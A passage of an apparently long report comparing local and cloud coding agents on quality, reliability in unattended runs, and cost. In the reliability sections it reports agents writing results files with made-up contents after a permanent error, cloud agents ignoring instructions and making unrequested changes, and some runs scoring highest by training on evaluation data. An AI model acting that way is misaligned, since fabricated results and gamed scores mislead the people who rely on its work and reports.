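The 7-billion-parameter model in the same test succeeded in 27 attempts at 16 bits and 25 with one of the 4-bit methods. At 16 bits, 17 of its successes came without running the code. With the 4-bit method, it ran the code at least once before every success, which seems to have compensated for some of the damage from quantization. Mistral's Devstral Small, by contrast, tried to run its code less often after quantization.

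*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including both leaders from the survey test, as agents handling simulated customer-service requests. On the telecom requests, Gemma 4 31B scored 66.7% at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of these were mistakes that the 16-bit version also made, but the 4-bit version made them about two and a half times as often.

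The score barely moved because the benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends a session, and the agent usually recovered well before that. When Jang and colleagues recounted the successes allowing only two failed calls, the 4-bit version fell 16.7 points behind. A coding agent whose harness lets it retry freely would probably lose time rather than fail outright, but lost time also matters on a slow local machine.

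Qwen3.6-35B-A3B almost never called a tool that wasn't available at either precision. Since it and Gemma 4 31B were so close on the survey tasks, this is a reason to prefer Qwen at 4 bits, though not a strong one. The tool-calling results come from customer service rather than programming, and Gemma's errors hardly increased on retail requests. Jang and colleagues found no significant harm to any model's score at 8 bits.

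Neither test went below 4 bits, so neither can confirm PrismML's figures for its three-valued weights.

### Why developers' own scores need caution

Developers usually publish benchmark scores when they announce a model, and the most familiar benchmark for coding agents has been SWE-bench Verified. It consists of 500 problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from that time, and succeeds if its changes pass the project's tests.

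OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified but has stopped relying on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the problems as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have been trained on them or their solutions. This can happen unintentionally because the problems come from public projects.

Some of the tests are also faulty. Useful Machines reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working solutions. The percentage applies only to the audited problems, not the whole benchmark, but the faulty ones number about 82, or 16% of the full set.

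Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, probably by different amounts for different models. A difference of a few points between a local model and a frontier model could come from either. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch also significantly upgraded its harness for the test in February 2026 and warns that scores from before and after the upgrade may not be comparable.

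OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. Frontier models' pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark for flaws as well.

A developer can also raise a benchmark score without contamination, by training the model on similar tasks. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the Qwen Team removed training tasks that overlapped with the benchmarks. But the bug fixes used in training still closely resembled the problems in SWE-bench. Such training is useful, but it probably improves the score more than it improves the model's handling of vague requests. The score may also not hold if a buyer uses a different harness, because the team found that training in one harness carries over weakly to others.

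### How far local models lag behind the frontier

Epoch AI estimates that the best models able to run on one top gaming graphics card match the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The newest models in its data date from August 2025. None of its four measures specifically tests coding agents. Two are sets of exam-style questions, and another is a ranking based on people's preferences between chatbot replies. Epoch says developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

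Epoch AI's more recent figure of four months is the average lag since January 2026 for the most capable open-weight models of any size, many of which need a server, so it does not update the estimate for a single card. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also includes an October 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail by 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity, again with no limit on size. It lists no new estimate for a single card between mid-September and mid-November.

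The measured lag between open and closed models depends on whether a benchmark's questions are public. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares the two on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. If public benchmarks understate the lag of small models by the same four months, Epoch's estimate for models that run on a single graphics card becomes 10 to 16 months. This rough calculation suggests that local coding agents are more likely to lag by about a year than by six months.

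The same lag in months can mean no difference in success rate on one task and a large difference on another. On the easiest firmware task, Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-5.4 both passed every time when they relied on their own tests. On the hardest, gpt-5.4 passed two runs out of three and Qwen3.5-27B passed none. A programmer who switches to a local model would lose little on work like the easiest task, but might lose most of the benefit of having an agent on work like the hardest.

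Newer cloud and local models have come out since that comparison. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that by November 2026 the institute was testing Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Local users have gone from Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.8-27B. Running these models on the same private tasks in the same harness would be the best way to measure today's gap. García-Carrasco and colleagues have published their code and data, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could at least repeat the local half of their test with newer models.

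### From a set task to an unattended run

The survey and firmware experiments gave the agent one task at a time, with a fresh start for each, and the firmware runs had a one-hour limit. These conditions make the comparison fair, but they leave out much of what happens when an agent works through a list of jobs unattended overnight.

An agent's success rate on single tasks is a poor guide to whether it will finish a long list of them. An agent that completes 75% of tasks would finish five in a row about 24% of the time if its failures were independent. But Gemma's failures on the survey tasks weren't independent. It completed 13 of the 20 tasks in all three attempts and never completed three others. It might complete a list of familiar tasks without trouble, but failing a single task like housing tenure could ruin any work that depended on it.

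The firmware harness also restricted the agent to the files it was supposed to change. The pass rates therefore don't measure how often a local agent would break other parts of a project, delete something the project needed or leave changes nobody asked for.

Nixon and colleagues don't recommend leaving their agents unsupervised. They expect researchers to use local models mainly for first drafts of scripts, which a person then checks, and they consider the checking especially important with smaller models. They found Ministral's income error only because they already had a correct dataset to compare with its output. Someone who leaves an agent to prepare new data overnight won't have such a dataset.

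## What goes wrong in long unattended sessions

An agent left alone overnight can write bad code, as the survey and firmware agents sometimes did. It can also stop after ten minutes, or spend hours repeating itself. The most detailed account of such failures on local models is *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026), in which one developer describes trying to get real programming work out of open-weight models between July and October 2026. It draws on 4,165 logged turns, each a request to the model and its reply, and on three small experiments.

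Jain keeps the logs private, so nobody else can check the counts. Jain is also developing self-hosted AI infrastructure that may become a commercial product, though most of the results would not help sell it.

### Four levels of working

Jain distinguishes four levels of success. At the first, the model loads and responds. At the second, it writes coherent text. At the third, the harness can read and carry out its tool calls. At the fourth, the finished code passes tests of its intended behavior.

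A setup can work at any of these levels and fail at the next. In the summer, Jain split a model across two laptops connected by Wi-Fi. Chatting with it felt usable, but coding sessions were too slow to be productive, and one 32-billion-parameter model took about five minutes to reload after each restart. In a September session with Claude Code, the tool calls worked, but the agent rewrote a feature the project already had, and some of its data was never updated. The type checker, which looks for mismatched data types, did not flag either problem.

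Gemma 4 E4B, which produced nothing valid in the survey experiment, failed at the third level. Long sessions test that level most, because every step requires another readable tool call.

### How a tool call goes missing

The harness may treat a malformed tool call as a closing message and stop the agent. Jain found eight saved replies in which Gemma 4 26B-A4B had started a malformed tool call and the software had not recognised any call. If an agent stops for this reason at step six of an overnight job, it reports no error and the user does not find out until morning.

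Such stops are hard to count afterwards. Of 492 requests that offered Gemma tools, 294 produced a tool call, 144 ended without one, and 54 have no saved reply. Many of the 144 were presumably proper final answers, but the log doesn't show which.

Some failures come from the software that connects the model to the agent. Jain used a gateway, a small program that translated messages between Claude Code and the local runtime. In one October session, the tool's arguments arrived in fragments, and the gateway replaced each fragment with the next instead of joining them. In another, the model never received the name of the working folder and had to guess where the files were. Jain also had to change the gateway so that it reported a broken connection as an error instead of a normal but empty reply.

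*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) reports similar faults in a comparison of runtimes. Between 120 and 137 benchmark runs ended in errors on each of llama.cpp, vLLM and SGLang, and all of these failed runs used Llama-3.1-8B. llama.cpp couldn't parse the model's tool calls, while vLLM and SGLang rejected conversations in which the model had made several calls at once.

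A tool call can also arrive intact and then fail, for instance because a server is briefly down. The model should usually repeat the call if doing so is harmless. After a temporary error like this, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. When Woo and colleagues moved the error from the tool's result to a note in a user message, the same five models responded correctly almost every time. This supports Gerganov's view that much of the trouble with local models comes from the software around them.

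Permanent errors had a worse outcome, as the models sometimes invented results. Woo and colleagues had the Qwen Code harness fetch data from a service, write a results file and test it, using models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. When the service refused access, the smaller model still wrote a results file, necessarily with made-up contents, in two of six runs, and the larger one did so in three of six. With a recovery feature that restated the error and added instructions to inform the user, all 12 runs reported the problem and none wrote a file. The samples are very small, but for a user returning to an unattended session, an invented results file is worse than a crash.

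### Losing the cache or running out of room

Jain compared how long Gemma 4 26B-A4B took to produce its first token with and without the benefit of prefix caching. The median wait was 69.4 seconds for 85 requests of 30,000 to 36,000 tokens with nothing to reuse, and 2.8 seconds for 280 requests that reused at least 90% of their text.

These requests came from Jain's own work, not a controlled test, and may also have differed in other ways, such as the runtime or the machine. The 25-fold difference is therefore not a reliable estimate of the improvement from fixing a cache. A working cache almost certainly shortens the wait, though, because processing 2,000 tokens takes less time than processing 30,000. Over 50 steps, waits of 2.8 seconds add up to a little over two minutes, and waits of 69.4 seconds to 58 minutes.

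A small change early in the conversation is enough to lose the cache. For example, a harness might put the current time in its standing instructions, or resend an old tool call with slightly different text. A side request, such as one for a session title, can also push the main conversation out of the cache if the runtime holds only one conversation at a time. Of 65 side requests in Jain's saved sessions, 44 reused no earlier text.

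Losing the cache can end a run only if there is a time limit. Qwen3-Coder took a median of 135.6 seconds to begin its reply in 29 requests without cache reuse. In a later experiment, Jain limited an entire delegated job to 120 seconds, so a job that started this slowly would have timed out before the model wrote anything.

Cloud agents lose caches too. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) found in *Identical Runs, Different Results* that Claude Code reused more than half of its prompt in none of 338 requests to one hosted model, but in 296 of 303 requests to a newer version of that model. Cloud users mostly notice a lost cache as a higher bill, while local users notice a longer wait.

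When a long session nears the limit of the context window, the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) warns that this can lose earlier instructions. In the four-hour workshop it describes, 32 of 37 active participants went through at least one compaction, even though their model in Claude Code had a window of a million tokens. A 24 GB graphics card running Qwen3.8-27B has room for about 64,000 tokens, so a local agent doing similar work would have to compact far more often.

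Jain set the compaction threshold artificially low in 12 tests with a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model. Compaction occurred in six, always in a helper agent. None of the six helpers completed its task, though one was labelled a pass.

Forgetting can have other causes. In *Self-hosted LLMs as agentic coders*, a developer writing as lezli01 describes wanting a local agent to take over whenever a cloud subscription reached its limit. On a laptop with a 12 GB graphics card, the models had forgotten most of what they'd agreed with lezli01 by the time they finished a job. Splitting the project's instructions into smaller files to save context made almost no difference.

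### How errors add up, and why they needn't

Jain's gateway recorded timing for 2,816 turns. Four types of error affected 154 of them (5.5%): 74 empty replies, 44 broken connections, 21 replies that the software cut off for repetition, and 15 failed jobs.

Suppose every turn has this chance of an error, that errors are independent, and that nothing ever recovers. The chance that a run of *n* turns escapes them all is then

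chance of no error = (1 − 154/2,816)ⁿ

By this calculation, the chance of getting every turn right falls below half by the thirteenth turn and is about 6% after 50. Lower error rates only delay the fall. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which each step is 99% reliable, and the chance of getting every step right still drops below half at 69 steps.

Real agents recover from many errors, so the 6% isn't a forecast of how many runs succeed. A harness can resend a request that got an empty reply, and a model can correct a tool call after it gets an error message. At the Claude Code workshop, 57 of 5,816 tool calls went wrong, and the agent fixed most of them on its next attempt.

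*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found misbehaviour in 29% of about 42,800 runs of Meta's cloud coding agents. The agents ignored instructions, made changes nobody had asked for, got stuck in loops or kept failing to use a tool. Nanda and colleagues built a second program that watches for this and sends the agent advice. Of the runs where it intervened only once, 91% recovered. A language model classified a run as recovered if, based on the next 15 steps, the agent had stopped misbehaving and was making progress, even if it had not finished the task.

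Recovery changes the sum a great deal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a figure for SWE-agent, an early harness, running GPT-4: after one failed edit, it eventually got the edit right 57.2% of the time. These are the results for 50 turns at Jain's error rate, if the errors remain independent:

| Share of errors the agent recovers from | Runs with no fatal error |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
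| 57%, as with SWE-agent's failed edits | 31% |
| 91%, as with single interventions at Meta | 78% |

Neither recovery rate comes from a local model or from Jain's types of error, so the table shows only how much recovery matters. For an unattended local agent, a harness that retries well is at least as important as a model that rarely makes errors.

The errors aren't independent. A mismatch like the one between Llama-3.1-8B and llama.cpp can break run after run with one model without affecting the others. If Jain's 154 errors were concentrated in a few bad sessions, more than 6% of 50-turn runs would have avoided them, while the bad sessions would have had little chance of doing so.

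A model that has its own earlier mistakes in the conversation also tends to make more of them, a pattern called self-conditioning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that between 20% and 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks looked like this, though none of the three was about programming. Something similar may have happened to lezli01 on a desktop with a 24 GB card. The models there did better than on the laptop but left out tests or required functions. When lezli01 tried again with stricter instructions not to miss anything, the agent got stuck in a loop 9 times out of 10, and lezli01 never found the cause.

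Jain's 5.5% figure excludes wrong code because the gateway could detect only failed replies. A run with none of the four errors could still do the task incorrectly.

### When a cloud model hands the coding to a local one

Jain tested the fourth level by having a cloud model supervise a local one. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, read the project and described the change needed. A local model wrote the code, Opus decided whether to apply it, and hidden tests checked the result. Opus also did whole jobs itself for comparison. The jobs were short, so they provide little evidence about endurance, but they show how much of a local model's work is usable when no person is there to correct it.

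The first experiment used five programming tasks in TypeScript, with three attempts at each. The local model was Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B, compressed to roughly three bits per parameter. Opus alone passed all 15 runs. When Opus delegated to the local model, 12 of 15 runs passed, and 14 of 15 passed when Opus could also divide a job into several packages. Opus divided the job in only five of those 15 runs, and a difference of two passes is well within chance. All 26 successful delegated runs kept the local model's code.

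The local model did this well even though Jain's software didn't pass on a separate list of constraints that Opus had written. The software also cut off the ends of two long prompts, both in runs that failed. The tests are also open to doubt, because an AI assistant helped write them and no copy from before the runs survives to show that they stayed the same.

The second experiment used 15 small purpose-built projects and had stricter rules. The local model had one attempt and 120 seconds. It had to return its code inside a single block of JSON and keep the parameter names of every exported function unchanged. Opus passed 45 of 45 when it worked directly. When Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2 wrote the code, 12 of 45 passed. In a follow-up on the same tasks, Qwen3-Coder, now at four bits, passed 0 of 45.

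| What happened to the delegated job | Nemotron | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with the local model's code | 11 | 0 |
| Passed after Opus rewrote the code | 1 | 0 |
| Software rejected it for changed parameters | 13 | 26 |
| Software rejected it for invalid JSON | 4 | 13 |
| Opus read the code and rejected it | 8 | 5 |
| Ran out of time | 6 | 0 |
| Other interruption | 2 | 1 |

Jain's software rejected 39 of Qwen's 45 answers before they reached Opus. Many of these broke the rule about parameter names in a harmless way. Programmers often put an underscore before the name of a parameter that a function doesn't use yet, and the unfinished code in these projects followed that custom. When the local models filled in a function, they sometimes removed the underscore, as a person might.

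After the experiments, Jain ran the hidden tests on the 36 answers that had failed only for this reason, without editing them. Nineteen passed, 12 from Qwen and 7 from Nemotron. They don't count as successes, because Opus never reviewed them, but they make 0 out of 45 a poor measure of what Qwen3-Coder can do. Counting them would raise the scores to only 12 of 45 for Qwen and 19 of 45 for Nemotron, still far behind Opus working alone.

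Jain also replaced 16 sessions that a subscription limit had stopped before any model ran, although the written plan said to keep every scheduled session. Counting the 16 as failures lowers the direct result to 37 of 45 and Nemotron's to 8 of 45. The replacement figures are probably better for comparing the models. But for someone planning to leave a cloud agent running overnight, the eight direct sessions that never started are real failures, of a kind that a fully local setup avoids.

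Nemotron's 12 passes all came from five of the 15 tasks, so rerunning the other ten would probably not help much. Telling the model what was wrong might help, since detailed failure reports helped Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in the firmware experiment. Jain proposes allowing one repair after a rejection but hasn't tried it. In Jain's tests, delegation also used more of the cloud model's paid capacity per success than direct work did.

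### How much identical runs differ

With three attempts per task, luck can explain much of the difference between two agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured the effect of luck by giving coding agents the same job 584 times. Each agent received a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, and could run up to 40 experiments to improve it. They then scored the result on a hidden set of a million flights by its AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The models were open-weight but ran on hosted services rather than local hardware.

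In the main part of the study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of harness and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between runs of one combination was 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst combinations were 0.0095 apart. With three runs each of two harnesses on the same model, the worse harness would have come out ahead in 28% to 44% of comparisons. Telling the two apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

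Some of this variation may come from the hosted services, which can change software or get busier from one hour to the next. A local setup removes that source. It can also remove the randomness in how a model picks its words. Woo and colleagues used a runtime that reproduced all 630 repeated test conversations token for token. This makes faults much easier to track down, but an agent that always does the same thing will also repeat the same failures every night.

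The flight experiment is the best evidence here that open-weight models can keep working for a long time. All 312 runs in its main part ended with a program that could be scored, and every run that followed the rules beat its starting program. But mistakes were easy to recover from in this task, because a bad idea used up only one experiment and the agent could go back to a version that worked.

One way to exploit the variation is to run a job several times and keep the best result, especially on a local machine, where extra attempts cost little. Keeping the best of three raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst combinations. But ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, for example by training on data that the agent was supposed to use only for evaluation. These ten included the seven highest scores, so someone who simply took the top result in the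 morning would probably pick one of them. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore advise rejecting rule-breaking runs before ranking the rest. They also found that the programs kept only a third of their improvement on flights from the following year.

### Stopping a run that will probably fail

Failed runs tend to last longer than successful ones, so they can use up most of a night. *AGENTSTOP* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a MacBook with an M1 Max chip, where a 4-bit Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 94 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, or 18.8%. Successful runs averaged 275 seconds and 1,467 milliwatt-hours, while failed ones averaged 544 seconds and 3,005 milliwatt-hours. At those averages, failed runs took about 61 of the laptop's 69 hours. Newer models would probably waste less.

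AgentStop is a small program that tries to end runs early when they are likely to fail. The runtime calculates a probability for each token the model produces, and a very low probability suggests that the model was uncertain. AgentStop takes the ten lowest probabilities from each step so far. It also measures how much the model wrote and how much each step repeats the previous one, since repetition may indicate a loop. A classifier trained on earlier runs then estimates the chance of success, and AgentStop ends the run if the estimate is too low. The check uses almost no energy because the runtime has already calculated the probabilities.

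Pham and colleagues estimate that checking at the fifth step would cut the energy wasted on coding tasks by 18% to 19% and lose fewer than 5% of the 94 successes, or at most four. They based this estimate on recordings of completed runs and didn't stop any agents mid-run.

The classifier is fairly weak. Given one run that will succeed and one that will fail, it ranks them correctly 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Making it stricter can backfire, because stopping a run that would have succeeded wastes all the energy already spent on it. When Pham and colleagues tested question-answering agents, a classifier trained on one model did not work on another, so the owner of a new local model would probably have to collect new training runs before using one.

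A step limit needs no classifier. The agent could take up to 100 steps per problem, but no run longer than 60 steps produced a correct answer. The right limit will differ for other models and harder jobs, but a user could find it from a few dozen logged runs.

Neither method can determine whether a finished job is correct. AgentStop relies heavily on signs of uncertainty, so it will usually let a confidently wrong model continue.

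## What local running costs compared with a cloud service

An agent that fails all night on a laptop wastes a few cents of electricity, while the same failure can cost dollars on a cloud model billed by the token. But the user has to buy the local hardware first. At late-2026 prices, a programmer who bought a top gaming card to replace a $100 subscription would need about five years to recover the price. Running agents locally mostly saves money for people who already own suitable hardware or would otherwise have much larger cloud bills.

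### The break-even calculation

The time a local machine takes to pay for itself is

months to break even = hardware price ÷ (cloud spending avoided − electricity − value of extra time)

The amounts in brackets are monthly. Extra time means the hours of setup and repair that the cloud service wouldn't have needed.

Suppose a $3,000 computer replaces a $200-a-month cloud plan and uses $15 of electricity a month. It saves $185 a month and pays for itself in about 16 months. If its owner also spends time worth $120 a month on extra work, the saving falls to $65 a month and the computer takes 46 months to pay for itself. If that time is worth $185 a month or more, the computer never pays for itself.

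Only cloud spending that stops counts as savings in the formula. Raschka and Ellis both run local models but still pay for cloud ones, so they save only the amount they have cut from their cloud bills. If a programmer needs a new laptop anyway, the hardware price in the formula is only the cost of the additional memory. One-off costs, such as the value of a weekend spent getting the harness and runtime to work together, are added to the hardware price.

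### A 32 GB card against a subscription

Anthropic sells its Pro plan for $20 a month, and its *What is the Max plan?* lists a plan with five times the usage at $100 a month. Both include Claude Code. Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* describes an earlier $200 tier with 20 times Pro's usage per session, and Ellis also gives $200 as the price of a top coding plan.

This example uses Nvidia's RTX 5090, the 32 GB card on which Hessling ran a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model at 55 tokens per second. It costs at least $5,000, according to Tom's Hardware (*Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*). That price covers only the card, so the example assumes the programmer already has a compatible desktop computer.

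Electricity for a laptop costs very little. The MacBook that Pham and colleagues tested used an average of 2.7 watt-hours per problem over about eight minutes, or roughly 20 watts. Running nonstop at that rate for a month would use 14 kilowatt-hours. That would cost less than $2 at the Taiwanese industrial rate of $0.134 per kilowatt-hour used in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026).

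A desktop with a large graphics card uses much more electricity. If it draws 600 watts and runs eight hours a day for 22 days, it uses 106 kilowatt-hours, which cost $14 at the same rate. Running it around the clock would quadruple that, and many households pay more per kilowatt-hour. The table below uses $15 a month for electricity and $35 an hour for extra time, which is what Peng and colleagues estimate a senior engineer in Taiwan costs an employer.

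| Extra time per month | Months to replace a $100 plan | Months to replace a $200 plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 27 |
| 1 hour | 100 | 33 |
| 2 hours | 333 | 43 |
| 3 hours | never | 63 |
| 5 hours | never | 500 |
| 6 hours | never | never |

Against the $20 Pro plan, the card would take 83 years even with no extra time at all.

The result depends most on the extra time, which nobody has measured for a typical local user. At $165 an hour, the rate Ellis's figure for Uber implies, about half an hour a month cancels the saving on a $100 plan. One evening spent on a fault like rvernica's missing line breaks could cancel several months of savings.

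These calculations leave out the card's resale value, which could considerably shorten the time it takes to break even. They also hold only if the local model fully replaces the cloud model. If it can't do some of the work, the owner has to do that work by hand or pay for a cloud model.

### What caching does to a cloud bill

Many companies and some individuals pay for each token through an API, the interface that lets a program use a provider's model. A coding agent resends the conversation at every step, which could make these bills very large, but providers charge less for input they have already processed (a caching discount).

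For Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens of new input, $6.25 for input it stored in the cache and $0.50 for input it read back. Output cost $25 per million tokens. At the full input price, the 578,000 input tokens in Raschka's Claude Code run would have cost $2.89. If the provider had read them all from its cache, they would have cost $0.29. A real run costs something in between, because each piece of text has to be stored in the cache before it can be read back.

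Any comparison that uses the full input price therefore makes local running look much better than it is.

### One developer on Claude and then on a company cluster

Peng and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of actual costs. They work for Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, and the paper's first author was the only test subject. For 28 days from 11 May 2026, the first author worked on a large company project using Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and later 4.8. For the next 28 days, the first author used OpenCode with GLM-5.1 and later GLM-5.2, open-weight models that ran at 4-bit precision on a company cluster. Both periods had the same automatic checks and human reviews.

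GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and needs at least four of Nvidia's B200 data-centre GPUs. Peng and colleagues priced the four at a market rental rate of $16 an hour in total. If a company reserved them around the clock for one developer, it would pay for 672 hours a month. If many developers shared them, each would be charged for 160 hours, a standard working month. The researchers also estimated the cost of repair time, allowing 15 minutes per repair.

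| Cost over 28 days | Claude through the API | GLM, shared hardware | GLM, reserved hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $8,785 | $2,560 | $10,752 |
| Power, staff and space | none | $893 | $893 |
| Repair time | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| Total | $9,774 | $5,859 | $14,051 |
| Computing cost per million tokens | $0.57 | $2.83 | $11.87 |

The shared cluster cost 40.1% less than the API in total, and the reserved cluster cost 43.8% more. The API was still much cheaper per token. Anthropic's servers read 99.3% of the input from the cache, which cut the bill by 88.6%. Without caching, it would have been $77,059.

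The API bill was still larger than the shared cluster's because the Claude setup processed 15.3 billion tokens and the GLM setup only 0.9 billion. The two setups produced similar amounts of code, about 76,000 new lines with Claude and 80,000 with GLM, excluding documentation. Claude Code sent an average of 480,000 tokens per request.

The reason for this 17-fold difference matters most in the cost comparison. At Anthropic's prices, the GLM period's tokens would have cost about $1,280, even with that period's lower caching rate of 86.4%, well below the $3,453 for the shared cluster and its upkeep. The cluster therefore saved money if Claude's results depended on those very long prompts, but not if a leaner harness could have got the same work out of Claude with far fewer tokens. The study can't show which is true because the harness changed along with the model.

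The shared price also depends partly on how hours are counted. The agents ran around the clock in both periods, often unattended, but the shared calculation charges for only 160 hours. The paper estimates that the cluster stops being cheaper once one developer's share exceeds about 405 of the 672 hours.

### The cost of repairs

Repairs made up 45.9% of the developer's commits (saved sets of changes) with Claude (113 of 246) and 74.9% with GLM (275 of 367). The longest unbroken series of repairs was 18 commits with Claude and 58 with GLM.

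At 15 minutes each, the additional repairs took 40.5 hours, which cost $1,418 at $35 an hour. The shared cluster saved $5,332 on computing and upkeep, so it was still cheaper than the API. The API would have been cheaper at wages above about $132 an hour, but Peng and colleagues tested only wages between $27 and $45.

A commit counted as a repair if its message contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "correct", so a corrected typo would count as well as a serious fault. The developer wrote the messages knowing what the study was testing, which could have affected the share of commits counted as repairs. A change in how often the developer committed work could also have affected it.

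Repairs to tests and the systems that run them probably hid part of Claude's advantage. There were 47 of these repairs in Claude's period and 30 in GLM's, often for reasons unrelated to the model's code. Without them, the counts are 66 repairs with Claude and 245 with GLM. Large changes made up a bigger share of commits in Claude's period (35.0% against 23.4%), but GLM had a higher share of repairs within each size group (small, medium and large).

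Other differences put GLM at a disadvantage. The developer used it second, on a project that had grown by about 91,000 lines. It also ran at 4 bits in a general-purpose harness, while Anthropic designed Claude Code around its own models. Because there was only one developer, who used the models in a fixed order, the results can't show how much of the gap came from the model itself. They do strongly suggest that moving to the cluster affected quality.

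### Why a cluster is not a laptop

The cluster's 40.1% saving doesn't apply to a laptop or a single graphics card. GLM-5.2's weights are 465 GB, about 20 times the size of the models that fit on a 24 to 32 GB card. The model generated around 185 tokens per second, compared with the 30 that Raschka gets from a much smaller model. A company can also spread the cost of idle time and maintenance over many developers. Peng and colleagues budget only $30 per developer per month for an engineer to look after the cluster, while someone running a local model has to maintain it themselves.

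The smaller machine also has cost advantages, because its owner may already have it and it needs no server room. The price of one RTX 5090 would cover only 313 hours of renting the four B200s.

A smaller model will probably need more repairs than GLM did, though the study didn't test one. Even a tenth of GLM's extra repair time would be four hours a month, which would more than cancel the saving on a $100 plan in the earlier table. But few subscribers use their agents as heavily as this developer did, so their extra repair time may be less than four hours.

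### Paying a cloud model to supervise a local one

Jain also calculated the cloud cost of the delegation experiments, using list prices for Claude Opus 5.5. On the 15 small projects, Opus cost $0.153 per verified success when it worked alone and $1.313 when it delegated the coding to Nemotron.

Nemotron's low success rate explains much of this gap, but delegation cost more even before counting failures. The average delegated session cost $0.350 in Opus usage, more than twice the $0.153 for a direct session. Opus had to describe the job, read the answer and sometimes deal with a rejection, which for a small job took more tokens than writing the code. In the earlier experiment, where most delegated runs passed, delegation still raised the cloud cost per success from $0.136 to $0.214, or to $0.199 when Opus could divide the job.

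Jain didn't measure the cost of the local hardware, electricity or labour. Including them would make delegation look even worse. The dollar amounts are also estimates from token counts, because the cloud sessions ran on a personal subscription.

Delegation might do better on jobs that need a lot of code and little explanation, but these experiments didn't include any. Jain also cites a system called Scrouting that reverses the roles, with a small model searching the project and larger models then making the fix. It solved 159 of 266 tasks at about a fifth of the cost per solution of the best single model, which solved 158.

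Splitting the work by task avoids paying for supervision. Peng and colleagues simulated sending the largest changes to Claude and the rest to GLM, and the total cost was 26.3% lower than with Claude alone. Using GLM for everything saved 35.3% but led to more repairs. The simulation assumes that each model would keep the same repair rate on the other's tasks, which nobody has checked.

### How use and prices move the break-even point

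A $5,000 card that lasts three years costs $139 a month whether or not it is used. If its owner processes 10 million tokens a month, the hardware cost is about $14 per million. At 900 million tokens a month, roughly what GLM processed in its four weeks, the cost falls to 15 cents per million. Running jobs overnight can therefore lower the cost per token, but it saves money only when the extra tokens lead to usable work.

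Cloud prices have been falling. Jain gives Opus 5.5's list prices as $4 per million tokens for new input and $20 for output, each 20% less than for Opus 4.8. The price of cache reads, which made up 87% of the API bill in the Pegatron study, fell by 60%, from $0.50 to $0.20.

At the new prices, the Claude period's tokens would cost about $3,990 instead of $8,785. Repair time would bring the total to about $4,980. The shared cluster, at $5,859, would go from 40% cheaper to 18% more expensive, so a price cut within months would reverse the study's main financial result. This assumes that Opus 5.5 would use as many tokens and need as many repairs, and that the cluster's costs haven't changed. Newer open-weight models might need fewer repairs too.

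A buyer of local hardware takes on this risk alone. Someone with a $500 monthly API bill and the same mix of charges could expect a $5,000 card to pay for itself in about 10 months. If API prices then fell as they did between these two models, it would take almost two years.

Subscription prices could rise. The Decoder's *Anthropic adds $200 premium subscription for heavy Claude users* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's $200 plan wasn't profitable, which supports Ellis's suspicion that providers subsidise flat-rate plans. A provider can also tighten usage limits without changing the price. So far, though, the deal hasn't obviously worsened. Anthropic now includes $100 of API credit a month with Max, which makes the plan effectively free for anyone who would have spent that much on the API anyway.

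Hardware prices have risen steeply. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999. About a year later it sold for $2,500 to $3,500, according to Kundu's *A $5,000 RTX 5090?*. TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the cheapest one in Germany cost over €5,200. If running models locally took no extra time, the card would have paid for itself in under two years at the launch price by replacing a $100-a-month plan, compared with almost five years now.

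Much of the upward pressure on graphics card prices comes from AI data centres, which buy so much memory that little is left for other products. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) tracked the lowest available prices in ten countries and found that graphics cards had become 35% more expensive in three months. Even the entry-level RTX 5050 rose from $310 to $420 in one month in the United States.

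People who bought early have gained from the shortage. But someone who paid $1,999 for a card could probably sell it for much more now, so keeping it just to run an agent has a cost too, which is the money they would get from selling it.

### Who saves money

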